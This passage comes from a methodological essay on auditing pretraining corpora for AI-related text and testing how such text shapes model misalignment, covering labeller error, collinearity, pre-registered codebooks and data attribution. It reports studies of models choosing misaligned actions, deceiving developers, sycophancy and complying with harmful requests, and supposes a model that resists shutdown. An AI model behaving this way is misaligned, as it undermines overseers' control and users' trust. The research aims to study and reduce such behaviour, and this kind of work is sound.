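For the misaligned stories, this gives a prevalence of (0.01376 − 0.01) / 0.94, or 0.4%. But the correction works only if the specificity is known very precisely. If it were 99.2% instead of 99%, the same observed rate would imply a prevalence of 0.61%, and if it were 98.8%, 0.19%. Checking the labeller on 1,000 documents from outside the category would estimate the specificity only to within about 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to about 1%.

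Error rates measured on a special test set may not apply to ordinary web pages. On the 491 test pages that Mendu and colleagues assembled, 87% of the pages that their GPT-4o prompt labelled Toxic were Toxic, and the prompt found 79% of all the Toxic pages. If few test pages contained more than one kind of harm, about a third were Toxic, and the prompt wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. At that rate, it would have labelled at least 6% of every web corpus Toxic, but it labelled only 2.1% to 4.1%. Using the 6% in the correction would therefore produce a negative prevalence. Ordinary web pages must be easier to judge than the test pages, most of which came from a screened set of likely candidates.

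Reading the flagged documents is usually more reliable. The invented sample has only 138 of them, and a careful reader would find that 38 belong in the category. Dividing 38 by the sensitivity of 95% gives the correct total of 40. The auditor doesn't need to know the specificity, because the reader has already removed the false alarms.

Estimating the sensitivity is harder, since the missed stories are hidden among thousands of unflagged documents. Suppose the AI blocklist flagged 9.3% of documents, and an auditor reads 500 of them and finds 25 stories about misaligned AI. That is 5% of the flagged documents, or 0.47% of the corpus. The auditor then reads 500 unflagged documents and finds no such stories. The usual rule of thumb, dividing three by the sample size, puts the upper limit on the rate among unflagged documents at 0.6%. Missed stories could therefore make up another 0.54% of the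 corpus, so the list might have missed more stories than it caught. To show that it missed fewer than one story for every ten it caught, the auditor would have to read nearly 6,000 unflagged documents without finding any, or have a second labeller with a different method screen them first.

### Strict counts, broad counts and the table behind them

Better labelling reduces mistakes but can't settle borderline cases, such as a film review that describes a murderous computer in half a sentence, or a customer's complaint that her sleep-tracking app "lied" to her. An auditor can report two counts instead of forcing these cases into or out of the category. The strict count includes only passages that clearly meet the definition and that every labeller accepted. The broad count adds passages marked "unclear" in a field that defines the category, and passages that only some labellers accepted.

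If the strict count is 28 and the broad count is 75, the prevalence is between 0.28% and 0.75%, depending on how the auditor treats borderline cases. Unlike a confidence interval, this range would remain even if the auditor labelled the whole corpus.

Reporting both the strict and broad counts also lets readers see whether a comparison between corpora depends on the boundary. If a second corpus has a strict count of 15 and a broad count of 40 in a sample of the same size, the first corpus contains more misaligned stories by either standard. If the second corpus's broad count is instead 90, which corpus contains more depends on the definition, and the auditor should say so.

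EleutherAI made a similar comparison with two filters. Both used only a blocklist on the main pretraining data. For the final 50 billion tokens, the broader filter still used only the blocklist, while the narrower one added further checks. The broader filter removed slightly more of the dangerous knowledge but also slightly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Reporting both results let readers see this tradeoff.

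Auditors should also report labeller agreement separately for each label field. One overall figure would average easy judgements, such as whether a passage is a news article, with hard ones, such as whether it approves of what it describes. Percentage agreement can also be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two labellers each mark 40 of the 10,000 documents as misaligned stories but have only 20 in common. They agree on 99.6% of the sample because both left nearly every document unmarked, but they agree on only a third of the 60 documents that either marked. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be about 0.5.

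Finally, the audit should include a cross-table, which counts the documents for each combination of two fields. For the invented sample, a table of mode against valence would look like this, with the 600 neutral documents left out:

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Narrated | 40 | 20 |
| Argued | 60 | 0 |
| Reported or described | 100 | 180 |

A reader who disagrees with the auditor's definition can calculate any of the four ratios from these six numbers. The zero shows that either the sample contained no reassuring arguments or nobody looked for them.

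In a real sample, many documents would belong in more than one row. If 15 of the 40 misaligned stories also contained an argument that AI is dangerous and the auditor counted them in both rows, the negative column would still add up to 200 but represent only 185 documents. The auditor therefore needs to state the number of distinct documents beside each total.

Printing the two or three tables that matter most and releasing the labels for every passage is more useful than printing a table for every combination of fields. With the labels, other researchers can redraw the boundaries without labelling the sample again. Printing every table isn't practical because, even without format and the type of conduct, the codebook's fields allow 1,728 combinations, and most of those would be empty in a sample with 1,000 relevant documents.

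## Which hypotheses each set of categories can test

Auditors should choose which counts to report based on the hypothesis they want to test. The experiments so far suggest six hypotheses about how text might affect a model's behaviour. Each needs a different count, and merging the wrong categories makes it untestable.

| Hypothesis | Count needed, with its label fields | Behaviour predicted | Merger that makes it untestable |
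|---|---|---|---|
| Models copy how AI characters talk. | Words spoken by AIs (speaker) | If AI characters in the corpus plead to stay on, so does the model | AI speech with stories in which AIs act but never speak |
| Models expect AI to act as AI is portrayed. | Portrayals of each grade (acting agent, mode, valence) | More misaligned portrayals lead to more misconduct, and more aligned ones to less | Misaligned portrayals with aligned ones |
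| Models adopt what people argue about AI. | Arguments for and against each claim (acting agent, mode, conduct, and whether the author asserts or denies it) | The model describes AI, and acts, as the prevailing arguments claim | Predictions of misconduct with denials |
| Models take traits from humans who resemble the Assistant. | Conduct of human helpers (acting agent, conduct, role, manner) | The model misbehaves in the situations where helpers do, such as after an insult | Helpers with all other human wrongdoers |
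| Models inherit habits from the dialogue format. | Requests and answers (format, speaker) | The model picks up the tone and habits of the answers, mostly in chat | Requests and answers with helpful prose in other formats |
| Any text about good or bad conduct by AI makes alignment salient. | All such text, whatever the grade (acting agent, conduct) | More of this text leads to better behaviour after reinforcement learning | This text with neutral mentions of AI |

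An auditor can use the same labels to test two hypotheses, but each needs a different calculation. Testing whether models expect AI to act as it is portrayed requires counting good and bad portrayals separately, while testing the salience hypothesis requires adding the two counts together. A "net negativity" score can't test salience because it subtracts one count from the other, so the two kinds of portrayal cancel out.

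The behavioural tests need to be as specific as the counts. A model that begs users not to switch it off would fit the first three rows of the table. A model that has only copied the speech of AI characters might beg and then do nothing, while one that expects AIs to resist shutdown should also resist when it has the tools to do so. Tests of salience also depend on timing. OpenAI suggests that such text speeds up what a model learns from reinforcement learning. If so, researchers would have to test the model at several points in that training, because two models could learn at different speeds and still finish with the same score.

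### Four kinds of text removed at once

Tice and colleagues' filtered model chose the misaligned action on 31% of matched questions, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Their blocklist removed science fiction about AI, safety writing, pages that named AI laboratories, and general machine-learning text all at once, so the drop might be due to removing any one of the four or some combination. The result fits the hypotheses about AI speech, portrayals and arguments equally well, because the filter removed most of the text relevant to each.

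The filtered corpus also had repeated documents in place of the removed text, a difference unrelated to AI. The repetition probably had little effect on the trained model's answers about AI, but there was no comparison model to check this.

Missing knowledge is a more serious rival explanation. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model probably had not learned the considerations that might lead an AI to deceive its developers. Such a model may answer as a decent person would. If so, the tone of the missing text hardly matters, and a dry technical account of why an AI might hide its goals could raise the misalignment rate as much as a novel about a murderous computer.

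Separating these explanations would take more filtered corpora:

- Four corpora that each lack only one kind of text: fiction, safety writing, pages about AI laboratories, or general machine-learning text.
- Four that lack all of it except one kind.
- A control that lacks an equal amount of text unrelated to AI, with repeats in its place.

The second group is necessary because the kinds of text overlap in what they teach. Novels and safety essays both contain the idea that an AI might deceive its makers. If either is enough to teach a model that idea, removing only the novels or only the essays will change nothing. A researcher who ran only those two tests would wrongly conclude that neither kind of text has any effect.

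The blocklist can't produce these corpora by itself, because the rule that flags the most documents (a term such as "robot" plus a negative word) catches both novels and essays. A classifier would have to sort the flagged documents by kind. It wouldn't need to run on the other 90% of the corpus, except to choose text for the control.

Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000, so nine new ones would cost about $315,000. Training each three times, to see how much results vary by chance, would bring the total to nearly $1 million.

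A much cheaper option is to take the finished filtered model and train it on another billion tokens, half of them from one of the four kinds of removed text. At the same price, the extra training would cost under $100 per model, not counting post-training. Tice and colleagues found that portrayals added this late had the largest effects on base models, so a difference between novels and essays should be easier to detect. But the text would be far more concentrated than it is on the web. If misalignment rose after half a billion tokens of novels, that would show that novels can make a model less aligned, but not whether they did so in the unfiltered model.

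### Two corpora with the same total

A merged count can hide a difference between two corpora. In an invented example, corpora A and B each have 500 billion tokens, of which one billion are "negative AI text". Most of this text is novels in corpus A and essays in corpus B. The corpora are otherwise identical.

| Millions of tokens | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about misaligned AIs | 800 | 200 |
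| Arguments that AI is dangerous | 200 | 800 |
| Total negative AI text | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose AI characters speak a tenth of the words in the stories, and researchers train one model on each corpus in the same way. The hypotheses then predict different results.

| What affects the model | Relevant tokens in A and B (millions) | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| How AI characters talk | 80 and 20 | A's model talks more like a fictional machine |
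| How AI is portrayed | 800 and 200 | A's model misbehaves more |
| What people argue about AI | 200 and 800 | B's model misbehaves more |
| Humans who resemble the Assistant | Nearly equal | None |
| Dialogue format | Equal | None |
| Salience of alignment | 1,000 and 1,000 | None |

The human characters are only nearly equal because A's extra novels also have people in them, but those novels make up just 0.12% of the corpus.

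An auditor who reports only the total would expect no difference between the models on any hypothesis. If A's model then behaved worse, the auditor would have to blame chance or something outside the audit, although separate counts would have pointed to the novels. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that measuring the effects of training data over broad groups of documents can conceal opposing effects.

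A result in which the two models behaved the same would be just as easy to misread. Stories and arguments might both have no effect, or every 100 million tokens of either might raise the misalignment rate by one percentage point, leaving both models' rates ten points higher than they would otherwise be. To find out, the researchers need a corpus C in which ordinary text about other subjects replaces all the negative AI text. If stories and arguments do equal harm, C's model will behave better than the other two. If the salience hypothesis is right, C's model will behave worse than the others after reinforcement learning. If none of this text matters, all three models will behave alike.

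Even with all three corpora, researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of AI speech from the effect of AI portrayals. AI characters speak a tenth of the words in every set of stories, so the two counts always rise and fall together. Researchers could separate the two effects with a fourth corpus containing stories in which the AI characters never speak.

### Counts that rise and fall together

Real corpora have a milder version of this problem, which statisticians call collinearity. A corpus with many blogs and forums is likely to have more amateur fiction about robots, arguments about AI risk and pasted chatbot conversations than one with few. A recent web crawl will probably have more of all three than an old one.

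Suppose a researcher has several corpora, each with a model trained on it, and wants to estimate the effects of stories and arguments separately. The usual method is to fit an equation of this form:

misalignment rate = a + b₁ × stories + b₂ × arguments + error

The estimates of b₁ and b₂ become less certain as the correlation r between the two counts rises. Compared with uncorrelated counts, the variance of each estimate is larger by this factor:

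variance inflation = 1 / (1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and the margin of error grows by the square root of that, about 2.3. If uncorrelated counts would have given an effect of 4 percentage points, plus or minus 3, correlated counts would give 4 plus or minus 7, which is too imprecise to tell whether stories have any effect. Restoring the original precision would take 5.3 times as many corpora with matching models.

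With more than two categories, r² in the formula becomes the share of variation in one count that the other counts together predict. That share can be high even if no two counts are closely correlated. If the other four categories predict 95% of the variation in the AI speech count, the variance of its estimated effect is 20 times what it would be if they predicted none.

Few groups have released both a corpus and a model trained on it, and many of these pairs are hard to compare because they differ in size or training method. Matlin and colleagues name DataComp-LM and DataDecide among the open testbeds for comparing ways of choosing pretraining data. But if the counts for two categories had a correlation of 0.9, even a testbed with 25 corpora would give only about as much information about their separate effects as five corpora with uncorrelated counts. Many public corpora are also different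 selections from the same web archive, so the amount of AI text may vary too little between them to detect its effect.

Collinearity gives a limited justification for merging categories. When two counts rise and fall together, researchers may be unable to separate their effects but can still estimate the combined effect quite well. At a correlation of 0.9, with both counts measured on the same scale, the estimated difference between the two effects has 19 times the variance of their estimated sum. A researcher with only existing corpora might therefore report that stories and arguments together raise the misalignment rate, but that their separate effects can't be determined from the data. The auditor should still publish both counts, because someone may later find corpora in which they are less correlated.

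The better remedy is to build four versions of one corpus, covering every combination of few or many stories and few or many arguments. The two counts would then be uncorrelated, so researchers could learn more about their separate effects from four models than from a much larger number of corpora found on the web, provided the effects are large compared with the variation between training runs.

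### Fixing the codebook before testing the models

Recording text field by field lets an auditor redraw a category in minutes, which is useful but also makes it easy to find patterns that aren't real. Suppose the auditor already knows that the model trained on one corpus behaves worse than the others, and that this corpus contains many sad stories about obedient machines. The auditor might then redraw the negative category to include a machine's regret at being switched off. The new count would match the models' behaviour only because the auditor used that behaviour to choose the category.

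This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly. If an auditor tries 20 definitions that have no real connection with behaviour, and each has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The chance is lower if the definitions overlap, but an auditor could try many more than 20, because the codebook allows 1,728 combinations of values.

The remedy is to settle the codebook before anyone on the audit sees how the models behave. The auditor publishes a dated document that contains:

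- the definition of each category as a search on the label fields
- the instructions for human labellers and the exact prompt for any model that labels text
- the hypotheses to test, the behaviour each predicts, and the size of difference that would count against it

The prompt belongs in the document because changing a few words in it can move a boundary as effectively as changing the definition.

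Labellers will still meet unforeseen cases. The auditor can settle these in a trial on a separate sample before the definitions are final. If the auditor thinks of a better definition after seeing the results, the report can include it as an exploratory finding for someone to test on new corpora. Matlin and colleagues set a similar standard for research that traces behaviour to training data, requiring researchers to check a prediction against evidence they did not use to construct it.

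Many results are already public, so anyone writing a codebook now may know that aligned portrayals lowered misalignment in a small model, or that models picked up the habits of helpers in stories. An audit that explains only published results is therefore weak support for its categories, even if the codebook is date-stamped. A correct prediction about a model that nobody had yet tested would be much better evidence.

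### Categories defined by their effect on a model

Some researchers start with a behaviour rather than with categories of text. They use measurements inside a model to find the training examples most closely connected with the behaviour, then look at what those examples have in common. The two main methods are data attribution and activation-based selection. Data attribution estimates how much each example changed the behaviour, for example by using influence functions. Activation-based selection picks the examples that most strongly activate a feature or direction associated with the behaviour.

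The main reason for this approach is that readers' categories may be the wrong ones, and there is good evidence for that concern. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The trained model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of general test questions. They estimated how much each example influenced those answers, then retrained the model without a fifth of the examples, 12 times for each selection. Removing a random fifth hardly changed the rate of misaligned answers. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

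All 5,900 examples would get the same label in most codebooks, so a count of bad advice would miss these differences. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model grade the examples on five properties: how wrong the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was and how confident the answer sounded. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But choosing training examples by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence did, and the researchers say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

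Influence functions usually trace one particular answer, so they often return training text that merely shares words with it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by choosing a direction in the model's activations that stands for a trait, such as "evil", and then estimating how much each training example strengthens activity along that direction. Kowal and colleagues tested the method on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained bad advice, insecure code or similar faults. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the trait more than the other methods they compared.

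A simpler version measures only how strongly each example activates the chosen direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the time influence functions needed. At that speed, one machine could score 500 million web pages of similar length in about 11 months, compared with more than 18 years for influence functions. Activation-based selection is therefore practical for a whole corpus if the work is split across many machines.

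Other recent work applies these methods to more traits. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) extracts a direction for sycophancy, checks that steering along it makes models more or less sycophantic, and uses it to investigate which training data contributes to the trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) searches the post-training data of the OLMo models without naming a behaviour in advance. It reports that a 32-billion-parameter model almost always refused harmful requests on their own but complied with 25% of them when the prompt also contained distracting material. An auditor might not have thought to write a category for the data behind that behaviour.

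These methods are circular as tests. If an auditor defines a category as the text that makes a model misbehave, then finding that models misbehave more after training on it shows that the influence scores are accurate. It doesn't support any of the six hypotheses, since the influential examples could be stories, arguments, forum answers or a mixture.

Activation-based selection has a subtler circularity. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents, they started from a short list of hand-picked features, prioritizing those whose descriptions mentioned harm, manipulation or mockery. That partly explains why the search found so many documents featuring villains. The chosen features do matter, since boosting randomly selected features almost never made the models misbehave. Fine-tuning on the retrieved documents also usually increased the activity of the feature used to retrieve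 them. But the researchers call the link between documents and features correlational, and they lacked the resources for the direct test of adding or removing such documents during pretraining.

Categories of this kind also change from model to model. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores across models from several families. For car advice, most models' scores correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. Two auditors using different models could therefore get different counts from the same corpus, even if neither made a mistake.

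They could also get different counts from the same model by using different attribution methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose a method because it supports the claim they want to make. An auditor who uses attribution should therefore name the method in advance, along with the codebook.

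High influence scores also need interpretation. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and others on toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The scores did not distinguish between common function words, odd tokens in otherwise harmless text, and passages that really were toxic. Suppressing only the relevant tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. A category of "high-influence documents" would have included a lot of harmless text without isolating the relevant tokens.

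Attribution is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. An auditor could take the 1,000 documents that most strongly affect one model's misaligned answers, mix them with 1,000 random documents, and give all 2,000 to labellers who don't know which are which. If human helpers who deceive someone appeared in 12% of the influential documents and 2% of the random ones, the auditor would have reason to predict that corpora with more deceitful helpers produce worse models. Testing that prediction would require a different corpus, a different model, and test questions that weren't used to choose the documents.
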